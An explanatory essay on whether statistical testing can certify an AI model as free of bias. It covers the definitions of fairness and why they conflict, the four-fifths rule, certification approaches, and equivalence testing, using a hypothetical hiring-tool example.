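# Whether statistical methods can certify that an AI model is free of bias

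## What it means to call a model free of bias

AI models rank job applicants, score credit applications and match faces to photographs. Their errors can harm some groups of people more than others, so employers, regulators and buyers often ask for written assurance that a model is "unbiased". Researchers disagree about whether statistical methods can support such an assurance, partly because "bias" has several meanings and a model can be free of bias in one sense but not in another.

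IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems, made the strongest form of the claim by advertising "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of those images, rather than on the millions of faces it advertised. The company settled. The order, which the FTC has since made final, bars IntelliVision from claiming a lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim.

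IntelliVision had never explained what it meant by bias. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, in a separate statement supporting the case, argued that a company that leaves the word ambiguous must be able to back up every reasonable reading of it. One such reading is that the software has the same rate of false positives (matching two different people) and the same rate of false negatives (failing to match two pictures of the same person) for every group. IntelliVision's software did not have equal rates. One commissioner's statement does not bind a court, but the reasoning should worry anyone about to sign an undefined claim, because under it a vaguer claim requires more proof.

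### The senses of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, a definition that doesn't refer to people or fairness. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased, while one that reads sometimes high and sometimes low, but is right on average, is only imprecise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between systematic distortion and random error, but adds that this definition is too narrow to cover the risks that bias poses.

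In a looser sense, bias is any tendency towards one result over another, and a model without it would be useless. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, give the example of autocorrect, which has to favour "the" over "teh". They also describe two identical dice, both weighted to land on six. A gambler secretly uses one against other players. Students make the other for a classroom challenge that allows any method and gives the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes. Both dice have the same physical tendency, but only the gambler's use is unfair. No working model is free of bias in this looser sense, and people who ask for certification do not mean the phrase literally.

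People who call a model free of bias usually mean that it does not discriminate against a protected group. A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. US law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than comparable people because of the trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group. For example, a minimum height for a job applies equally to everyone, but it turns away more women than men.

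Removing one form of discrimination can introduce the other. Suppose an employer lowers the pass mark for one group until both groups pass at the same rate. Two applicants with the same score can now get different results because of their group. The Justice Department raised a related objection in June 2026. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, takes the opposing view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She regards the disparate-impact provisions as a crucial protection for qualified workers whom an automated screen rejects for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A signer doesn't have to settle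 this dispute, but does have to specify which form of discrimination the statement rules out.

An accurate model can still lead to discrimination. Suppose a model predicts which employees their managers will promote, in a firm whose managers have long favoured men. The model may predict those promotions with no systematic error, and an employer who hires by its predictions will go on favouring men. The fault lies in the choice of what to predict, a danger that Emory and Grossman point out in their article. Elsewhere in the article they write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, though not the other way round, which seems too strong given this example.

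When a model writes text, complaints about bias often concern the content, such as a passage that demeans a group or an answer slanted towards one political side. The US government now uses "unbiased" in the political sense when it buys software. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets out two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) names them as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and states that agencies must enforce them in their purchasing. Vendors must measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. A language model could satisfy both principles and still rank women's résumés below men's, so a buyer who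 reads "unbiased" on a federal contractor's website should find out which meaning the contractor intends.

Finally, bias can enter through the people and institutions that use a model. If recruiters overrule a tool's rejections more often for men than for women, hiring will favor men even if the tool's recommendations favor neither sex.

### Where bias comes from

The senses above describe what is wrong with a result, whereas NIST's well-known classification sorts bias into three categories by cause. Systemic bias, as Schwartz and colleagues define it, arises from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It can occur without conscious prejudice, simply because the majority follows existing rules. Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the people the model will be used on, or when the model's mathematics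 fits them badly. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as when a user becomes complacent and stops checking automated recommendations.

A single disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups, can have causes in all three categories. If a hiring tool selects fewer applicants from one group, the reason may be that schools served the group badly, that the training data contained few of its members, or that managers underrated past employees from the group. An auditor cannot tell which from the disparity alone. The classification matters for certification mainly because statistical tests work best on the statistical category, and Schwartz and colleagues criticize efforts against AI bias for concentrating on that category and overlooking the other two. They also state that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system". This is an expert judgement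 based on a literature review, a workshop and public comments, not a mathematical proof, but it still counts against certifying that a system has zero bias.

### A screening tool and 1,000 applicants

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses an AI screening tool to decide which applicants to interview. The tool selects 150 of 500 applicants from group A and 140 of 500 from group B.

The model here is the trained program that gives each application a score. The system, which selects people, is the model together with its instructions, the surrounding software, thresholds such as the pass mark, and human users such as the recruiters who read the list. If the employer raises the pass mark, fewer people get through, and the proportion from each group may change, although the model stays the same.

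A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If the rate is 30% for group A and 28% for group B, the disparity is two percentage points. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.28 / 0.30, or about 0.93.

Those figures count decisions without regard to whether the decisions were right. To judge that, the employer also needs the base rate, the share of each group that truly has the property the tool is trying to predict. Suppose for a moment that 200 applicants in each group could do the job well, a base rate of 40% in both. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the tool selects, and a false negative is a suitable one whom it rejects. The selections might then break down like this:

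| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 150 | 140 |
| Suitable and selected | 130 | 90 |
| Unsuitable but selected (false positives) | 20 | 50 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 70 | 110 |
| False positive rate (share of the 300 unsuitable) | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| False negative rate (share of the 200 suitable) | 35% | 55% |

The selection rates are still 30% and 28%, but the tool now rejects 55% of suitable applicants from group B and 35% of those from group A. The impact ratio is 0.93, and it would be the same if the tool made mistakes at nearly equal rates in both groups. Real employers seldom have the full table, because they do not find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

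The 1,000 applicants are also only a sample. The population, the whole set of people that the claim is about, presumably includes next year's applicants, and another 500 people from group A would probably not have produced exactly 150 selections. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For a selection rate p in a sample of n people, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

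p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.30 and n = 500, group A's interval runs from about 26% to 34%. Group B's runs from about 24% to 32%. The "95%" means that if the employer drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 would contain the true rate.

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If this year's applicants were mostly recent graduates and next year's will not be, the sample does not represent the population, and the interval does not account for this mismatch. A larger sample of recent graduates would narrow the interval without making the sample more representative.

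### The four-fifths rule

The usual American standard for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a harmful disparity in selection. They generally do not treat a rate above that threshold as such evidence. In the example, the tool passes with an impact ratio of 0.93. Group B's selections would have to fall from 140 to below 120 for the ratio to drop below 0.8.

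The rule holds only "generally". Under the same section, a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Adverse impact is not automatically unlawful, since an employer can defend a procedure by showing that it is related to the job. The agencies normally look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process, and examine its parts only if that result shows adverse impact. A ratio calculated for the screening tool alone therefore covers only one step of what the rule was written to assess.

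The rule also has gaps, since the EEOC guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but expressly exclude the federal laws on age and disability discrimination. Disability fits group comparisons poorly in any case. Schwartz and colleagues explain that under US law, the question is often whether a test "screens out" an individual who performs badly on it because of a disability. A timed video interview might reject an applicant with a speech impairment who could do the job well, even if disabled applicants as a group passed at the same rate as everyone else.

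According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned in July to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. After the Justice Department's opinion, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) observed that employers were having a harder time deciding whether to keep testing for unintentional discrimination. Stopping would be risky because, as the National Law Review article stresses, disparate impact is part of the civil rights statute itself, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce whatever happens to the guidelines. The four-fifths rule can still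 be calculated even if the guidelines are rescinded, but a signer who uses it should present 0.8 as their own choice of threshold and justify it, since the agency behind the number is preparing to withdraw it.

### Audits and certificates

An audit is different from a certificate, though people often use the words interchangeably. An audit is an examination that produces findings, good or bad. An auditor of the screening tool could report that, among 1,000 applicants in a given period, it selected 30% of group A and 28% of group B, and that report would be true whatever the tool did afterwards. A certificate is a signed statement that a named system meets a stated standard, based on stated evidence. It commits the signer to a conclusion, and readers will normally rely on it for people who were not in the sample. Some laws require audits of hiring tools, but obtaining an audit does not in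 itself give an employer a certificate.

Suppose the vendor of the screening tool now sends a one-line document, "This model is free of bias", with the two selection rates and the ratio of 0.93 attached. The tool has passed the four-fifths rule and nobody has found anything wrong with it, but nobody has checked its error rates, tested it on two applications that differ only in the applicant's group, or watched what recruiters do with its list. The vendor does not state a standard, and makes the claim about the model although the evidence concerns the system. Is the tool free of bias?

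## Choosing a claim that can be true or false

Nobody can answer the question until someone defines "free of bias." The tool does well if the phrase means equal selection rates but badly if it means equal error rates, and by Commissioner Ferguson's reasoning the vendor may have to defend both readings. A signer is better off choosing one reading and stating it. People who work on certification disagree about how much even a well-chosen claim can achieve.

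### Four positions on certification

Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, are the most sceptical and consider zero risk of bias unattainable. They think better data, more testing, human oversight and consultation with affected people all help, but each has pitfalls, and even together they can't eliminate bias. One can object that other fields don't demand zero risk. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects, and a standard that no product can meet doesn't help a buyer choose between products. But Schwartz and colleagues want better methods of measurement, and they count whether a system "does what is claimed" as part of what makes it trustworthy, so their position leaves room for claims narrower than freedom from bias.

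Statisticians can support a narrower claim. The method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) requires only a model's predictions and the true outcomes for people whom the developer kept out of the training data. The auditor chooses a measure of disparity and a tolerance, the largest disparity that counts as negligible. The auditor then certifies a group only if the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that its disparity is within the tolerance. The same methods can put a numerical bound on a disparity. Cherian and Candès applied them to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, had denied that a "high risk" label was less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. Using data on 2,525 defendants with that label, Cherian and Candès certified the denial. They found with 90% confidence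 that Black defendants labeled "high risk" were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label.

A white paper from Know-Center, an Austrian research centre, reaches a similar view on practical grounds. A certifier should tell users that an application is "fair in the following sense" and describe that sense plainly, but never tell them simply that it is fair.

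However, this lets a developer try a dozen measures and certify the one that looks best. Know-Center proposes dividing the work. The developer proposes a definition and explains which groups are vulnerable, what the law requires where the tool will run, and how fair the process was before the AI was introduced. The certifier then computes the numbers and reviews whether the definition makes sense and whether it leaves out a harm. This should work if the certifier is willing to refuse certification. It still may not satisfy a court, since Know-Center concedes that the European Court of Justice judges discrimination by context and often by intuition, which statistical measures do not match.

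Standards bodies certify the organisation instead of the model. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) covers the competence of the outside auditors who certify organisations to that standard. BSI, the British standards body, offers this certification on its web page *ISO/IEC 42001*. There is a good case for certifying organisations, because a test result describes one version of a model, whereas an organisation that documents its risks and assigns responsibility for them has some chance of catching faults in the next version too. Good management can also address the human and institutional causes of bias, which statistical tests mostly miss.

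However, a well-managed company can still release a biased model. AIQI, which publishes guidance on the standard, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard focuses on organisational practices, while the EU AI Act targets individual systems. BSI acknowledges in a brochure that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation", but presents it as the foundation that most regulations expect, with documented risk assessments, controls and human oversight. That is a reasonable defence of the standard, but a buyer who asks whether a particular tool disadvantages women can't find out from a certificate about the vendor's management.

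Critics of auditing worry that a system can pass its tests while pursuing the wrong goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, cite a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. They argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its goal. They call this "bias laundering" because a political choice becomes a technical target and then gains the authority of an audit. They want auditors to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision.

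No statistic can settle whether a goal is legitimate, so an auditor who rules on it is giving a political opinion. But much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask is that the audit disclose the target, the alternatives the institution considered and the proxies it used. An auditor can check those facts without judging whether the goal is legitimate, and institutions could ask for them in the impact assessments and procurement reviews they already carry out.

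All four positions count against the vendor's one-line claim, so they are more compatible than they look. Only the statisticians' approach gives a signer the necessary statement about a particular system that evidence could prove false. The other three are useful mainly as warnings about what that approach leaves out.

### Four definitions of fairness

The signer now has to pick a measure. The law does not specify one, because US regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring impermissible bias, as Schwartz and colleagues observe. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, most of which are based on four ideas.

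Under equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity or demographic parity, every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this standard. On its own, the standard is easy to meet while still treating a group unfairly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn of firms that choose the "wrong" members of a group, possibly to prove a point. For example, an employer could interview the best 30% of one group and a carelessly chosen 30% of another.

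A model has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this "equalized odds" and recommends it because this criterion penalises models that work well only for the majority.

Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means that every group has the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of its selected members who truly have the property. If one group's PPV is lower, recruiters have a reason to discount the tool's recommendations from that group. Calibration is a closely related idea for numerical scores. For example, 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 should turn out to be suitable.

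Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues require that similar people receive similar treatment, which they write as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, judged only on what matters for the job. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for x, and D measures how much two such sets differ. For a decision between interview and rejection, D can be the difference in the chance of an interview. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may then differ in that chance by at most five percentage points. A strict pass mark breaks this rule, because it gives an interview to an applicant just above the mark and rejects a nearly identical applicant just below it.

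The definition depends on the distance, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Know-Center points out that a person may lack experience or education because of earlier discrimination, so even these seemingly fair grounds for comparing applicants may be unfair. No one can certify that a model meets the definition of individual fairness for a particular job until someone publishes a distance for that job.

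The screening tool from the earlier example scores as follows.

| Definition | Group A | Group B | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 30% | 28% | Decisions |
| Equal error rates: false positives | 6.7% | 16.7% | Outcomes for everyone, including rejected applicants |
| Equal error rates: false negatives | 35% | 55% | Outcomes for everyone, including rejected applicants |
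| Equal predictive value | 87% | 64% | Outcomes for selected applicants |
| Individual fairness | Unknown | Unknown | An agreed distance between applicants |

In practice, the choice of claim often depends on the last column. Employers seldom have outcomes for rejected applicants, and without them nobody can directly certify equal error rates, even if that would be the appropriate claim.

### Why the definitions conflict

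Both groups in that example had a base rate of 40%, so it was not mathematically unavoidable that the tool would perform worse for group B. When base rates differ, some of the definitions cannot be satisfied at the same time.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both sides could be right, and that the unequal error rates followed from the equal predictive value.

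The proof takes a few lines. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains np suitable people, and the tool selects all of them except the false negatives, which makes np(1 − FNR) correct selections, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all selections is correct, then for every correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the n(1 − p) unsuitable people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

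FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups, C and D, with base rates of 50% and 20%. For group C the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group D it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. In numbers of people:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 100 | 40 |
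| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable person in group C is four times as likely to be selected as one in group D. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.4. A developer could lower group C's false positive rate to 5%, but to keep the group's predictive value at 80%, the tool could then select only 100 of its 500 suitable people instead of 400. If the tool still selected 400, group C's predictive value would rise to 94% and no longer match group D's 80%.

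In Chouldechova's data, from Broward County in Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the formula gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants when the other two quantities are equal across the groups. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

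Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They ask for calibration within each group, and they also want suitable people to have the same average score in both groups, and unsuitable people likewise. Call these averages y and x. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it, so for a group with base rate p

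(1 − p)x + py = p

This simplifies to x + y = 1 for group C and 4x + y = 1 for group D. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the tool must be perfect, scoring every unsuitable person 0 and every suitable person 1.

The only other exception is equal base rates, which make the two equations the same. Chouldechova's formula also allows an exception for a tool that never selects an unsuitable person, since its predictive value is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses many suitable people. The results do not depend on how the scores are produced, so they also apply to a panel of human recruiters.

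Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose half of group C and a fifth of group D are suitable. If a tool selects 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable people in both groups, it selects 50% of group C and 32% of group D. The gap closes only if the tool selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make it no better than choosing at random.

Equal selection rates and equal predictive value can coexist at a single pass mark. A tool could select 100 people from each group, 80 of them suitable, though it would then miss 84% of the suitable people in group C and 60% of those in group D. But the two can't coexist across a whole range of scores when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no score can then have the same distribution in both groups and also indicate the same chance of being suitable in both.

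### Whether approximate fairness is enough

The proofs above concern exact equality, which few employers or regulators demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of rates that met all three conditions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

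A tool might have a predictive value of about 80% and a false negative rate of about 20%, with the two groups differing by the full five points allowed on each measure, in the direction that brings their false positive rates closer together. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 40%, the formula gives false positive rates of 16.4% and 16.0%, which are close enough for the tool to pass. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the false positive rates are 16.4% and 6.0%, and the tool fails.

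Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists of people to select that would meet their limits. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one at every list length. For one outcome of a Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4% and 11%, they found none, although the gap was only about six points. A small gap therefore helps but does not guarantee that such a list exists, especially when the outcome is rare. Because the search used the true outcomes to build the lists, it can prove that a fair list exists, but not that a developer could find one from application forms.

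Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. This is consistent with what Bell and colleagues found, since the practical question is how approximate. Matsui Smola and Smola quantify this for yes-or-no decisions. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the tool's true and false positive rates. If a tool selects 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable people, and the groups' base rates differ by 30 points, that sum must be at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points, though the signer can choose where the unfairness falls.

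Another reply is that base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a well-designed rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value if people adjust their behaviour to the rule. By Chouldechova's formula, an imperfect tool can do this only if the base rates become equal. The result is relevant to policy, but a signer has to certify the tool for the applicants who exist now.

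A tool that passes many approximate tests is still not certifiably fair in general. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness while the two groups' data differ, because some further criterion will always fail. For example, two groups can have the same average test score and the same spread of scores but differ in how many people score above 95. The theorem counts any measurable difference as a violation, including differences that nobody would consider unfair, so it should not worry a signer who certifies only the items on a stated list. Matsui Smola and Smola say that a limited class of criteria can be certified. Which criteria belong on the list is not a mathematical question, since fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

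### General-purpose language models

All of this assumes a tool with one use, but the same large language model may screen résumés and draft medical letters. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such model can meet even one serious definition of fairness across all its uses.

Group measures need a population, and a general-purpose model has no identifiable population. The relevant traits also change with the task. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing that information from the model would make it fairer for lending but could make it worse for medicine. Removing such traits from the training text can also remove other information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal",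 the reader loses the hint that she visited Brazil. Finally, two models that each meet a definition of fairness may fail it together when one's output feeds into the other.

This is an argument rather than a proof, and Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop it mathematically. They also claim that real-world systems cannot satisfy several group measures at once "even to an approximation", but the results of Bell and colleagues contradict this. The central point of the argument still seems right, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, let alone the fair outcome in each.

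They allow that a model could be evaluated in a specific context, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models so that outsiders can do this. They also hope that AI can help run such evaluations on a larger scale, and that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever way the context requires. Even then, a certifier would have to check each context. An employer can ask for a certificate that a language model, with fixed instructions, keeps bias within a stated tolerance when it ranks applicants for a given job, but nobody knows how to test a developer's claim that the model is free of bias in general.

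### The parts of a testable claim

A claim that evidence can refute has eight parts: the system version, the use, the population, the groups, the measure, the tolerance, the confidence level and the date. The version should include the pass mark, instructions and human steps as well as the model. The use should say what the model predicts, which partly answers Ragnedda and Ruiu.

The tolerance needs the most thought. A very large sample can reveal a disparity of a tenth of a percentage point, which may not matter to anyone, so Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test against a tolerance fixed in advance. The right tolerance depends on the legal and ethical context and on how common the favourable decision is. A five-point gap is modest when the selection rates are 30% and 25% (an impact ratio of 0.83), but very large when they are 6% and 1% (an impact ratio of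 0.17).

The confidence level limits the risk of one particular wrong conclusion, and the signer must check which one. Cherian and Candès guard against false certificates of good performance, which they consider worse than false alarms. Tang and colleagues use "certification" for the opposite finding, that a disparity exceeds the tolerance, and guard against false accusations. A tool can avoid that finding just because the sample is small. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. This is an even weaker assurance, because a tiny sample produces an interval so wide that it will usually contain zero. Anyone who relies on a certificate should insist that the party claiming the disparity is small bears the burden of proof.

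For the screening tool, the vendor might replace "This model is free of bias" with the following claim.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.1, with a pass mark of 70; recruiters make the final choice |
| Use | Choosing whom to interview for customer-service jobs, by predicting performance after one year |
| Population | Everyone who applies for these jobs at the employer's US sites |
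| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves |
| Measure | Difference between the groups' selection rates for interview |
| Tolerance | Less than 5 percentage points in either direction |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Date | Tested on applications from January to June 2026; expires in June 2027 or when the version changes |

The observed difference of two points is within the tolerance, but the claim is about everyone who applies. The vendor therefore still needs an equivalence test, which can support the conclusion that the true difference is smaller than five points.

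## Comparing two groups: what a sample can show

The vendor now claims that the two selection rates differ by less than five percentage points. To support this claim, the vendor needs evidence that any gap is small. A significance test, which many people would use here, can only provide evidence that a gap exists.

### How a significance test works

The tester begins by assuming that the screening tool has no gap in the population, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the sample.

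1. Find the observed gap, which is 30% − 28% = 2 points.
2. Find the standard error, which is roughly how far the gap in a random sample tends to fall from the gap in the population. For two selection rates it is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 500), or about 2.87 points.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error, which gives 2 / 2.87 = 0.70.
4. Look up how often a value from the standard bell curve falls at least 0.70 away from zero in either direction. The answer, about 49%, is the p-value.
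5. Compare the p-value with a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%. Because 49% is far above 5%, the tester keeps the null hypothesis and reports "no statistically significant difference".

The p-value of 0.49 means that about half of all samples this size would show a gap of two points or more even if the tool had no gap. It does not mean that the tool has a 49% chance of being fair.

The confidence interval is more informative. The 95% interval for the gap is 2 ± 1.96 × 2.87, or about −3.6 to 7.6 points, where a negative gap favours group B. The interval contains zero, so the result is not significant. It also contains seven, so a tester who started by assuming a seven-point gap could not reject that assumption either. A tool with that gap that selects 30% of group A and 23% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.77 and fails the four-fifths rule. The vendor's data can't distinguish such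 a tool from one that selects both groups at the same rate.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, warns that researchers often mistakenly conclude that an effect is absent because a test for it was not significant. In medicine, *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test merely failed to find a difference.

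### How sample size changes the verdict

A small sample makes a significance test easier to pass. Suppose a tool truly selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap few people would call negligible. If the vendor tests 50 people from each group, the tool has about a 79% chance of passing, meaning that the test finds no significant difference. The chance falls to about 62% with 100 people from each group and 4% with 500. A vendor who wants to pass therefore has an incentive to test as few people as possible.

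In very small groups, the test may be unable to detect any disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how many unfavourable decisions a group must receive before the result counts as significant. For example, if a tool rejects 70% of applicants overall, it will reject all eight members of a group by chance about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Because 6% is above the 5% threshold, an employer could reject all eight and still pass the test.

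Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a very small gap can be statistically significant. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models to predict reoffending, using a dataset described as having 250,000 records. The most accurate model's accuracy differed by 0.7 percentage points between Black and white people, which Joshi reported as a significant fairness violation. The p-values are probably too small, because Joshi treated 250 overlapping rounds of training as independent experiments. Even with correct p-values, a gap this small could be significant in a sample this large.

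Biased tools tend to pass a significance test when the sample is small, and nearly fair ones tend to fail when it is large. The test is useful for finding problems, since a significant gap is good evidence that some gap exists, but it shouldn't be the basis of a certificate.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies with a standard, anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. The company that runs the tool then has no reason to hand over data, because a lack of evidence favours it. If the auditor presumes that the tool does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

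Cen and Alur leave the choice to lawmakers and say it may depend on context. A presumption of compliance makes sense when a regulator wants to fine a company, much as courts presume innocence. Tang and colleagues' test guards against false accusations, but they also offer a more sensitive version for early warnings, which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations. With their settings and a large sample, the most sensitive version flags a tool exactly at the tolerance about 13% of the time, instead of 5%. But the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a tool is within tolerance, so a certificate needs the opposite presumption.

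An equivalence test starts from that presumption. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the tool passes only if the data rule this out. Drug regulators have long used such tests to establish that two medicines have practically the same effect in the body. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks each direction separately:

- To rule out a gap of five points or more in favour of group B, the tester calculates (2 + 5) / 2.87 = 2.44. The p-value is 0.7%, so the tool passes this part.
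- To rule out a gap of five points or more in favour of group A, the tester calculates (5 − 2) / 2.87 = 1.05. The p-value is 15%, so the tool fails this part.

A tool must pass both parts, so the vendor cannot make the claim.

A shortcut gives the same answer. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that a result passes at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the tolerance. For the screening tool, that interval runs from about −2.7 to 6.7 points, so it extends past the five-point limit and the tool doesn't pass. A 90% interval is enough for a claim made with 95% confidence because a true gap can't be above +5 and below −5 at once. A tool outside the tolerance can therefore pass by mistake in only one way, and the chance of that is at most about 5%.

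A tool that does not pass is not necessarily biased. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend three verdicts. A tool passes if its interval lies entirely inside the tolerance and fails if the interval lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses the edge, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data collection. The screening tool gets this third verdict.

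Huang and Hooker tried the method on car insurance prices that 34 companies in Illinois quoted for the same hypothetical driver in different postal areas. All 34 companies failed. After adjusting for risk and location, quotes were between $34 and $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were not white. The insurance industry had disputed an earlier analysis of these data because the measure of risk was an average across insurers. Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration and do not pass judgment on any company.

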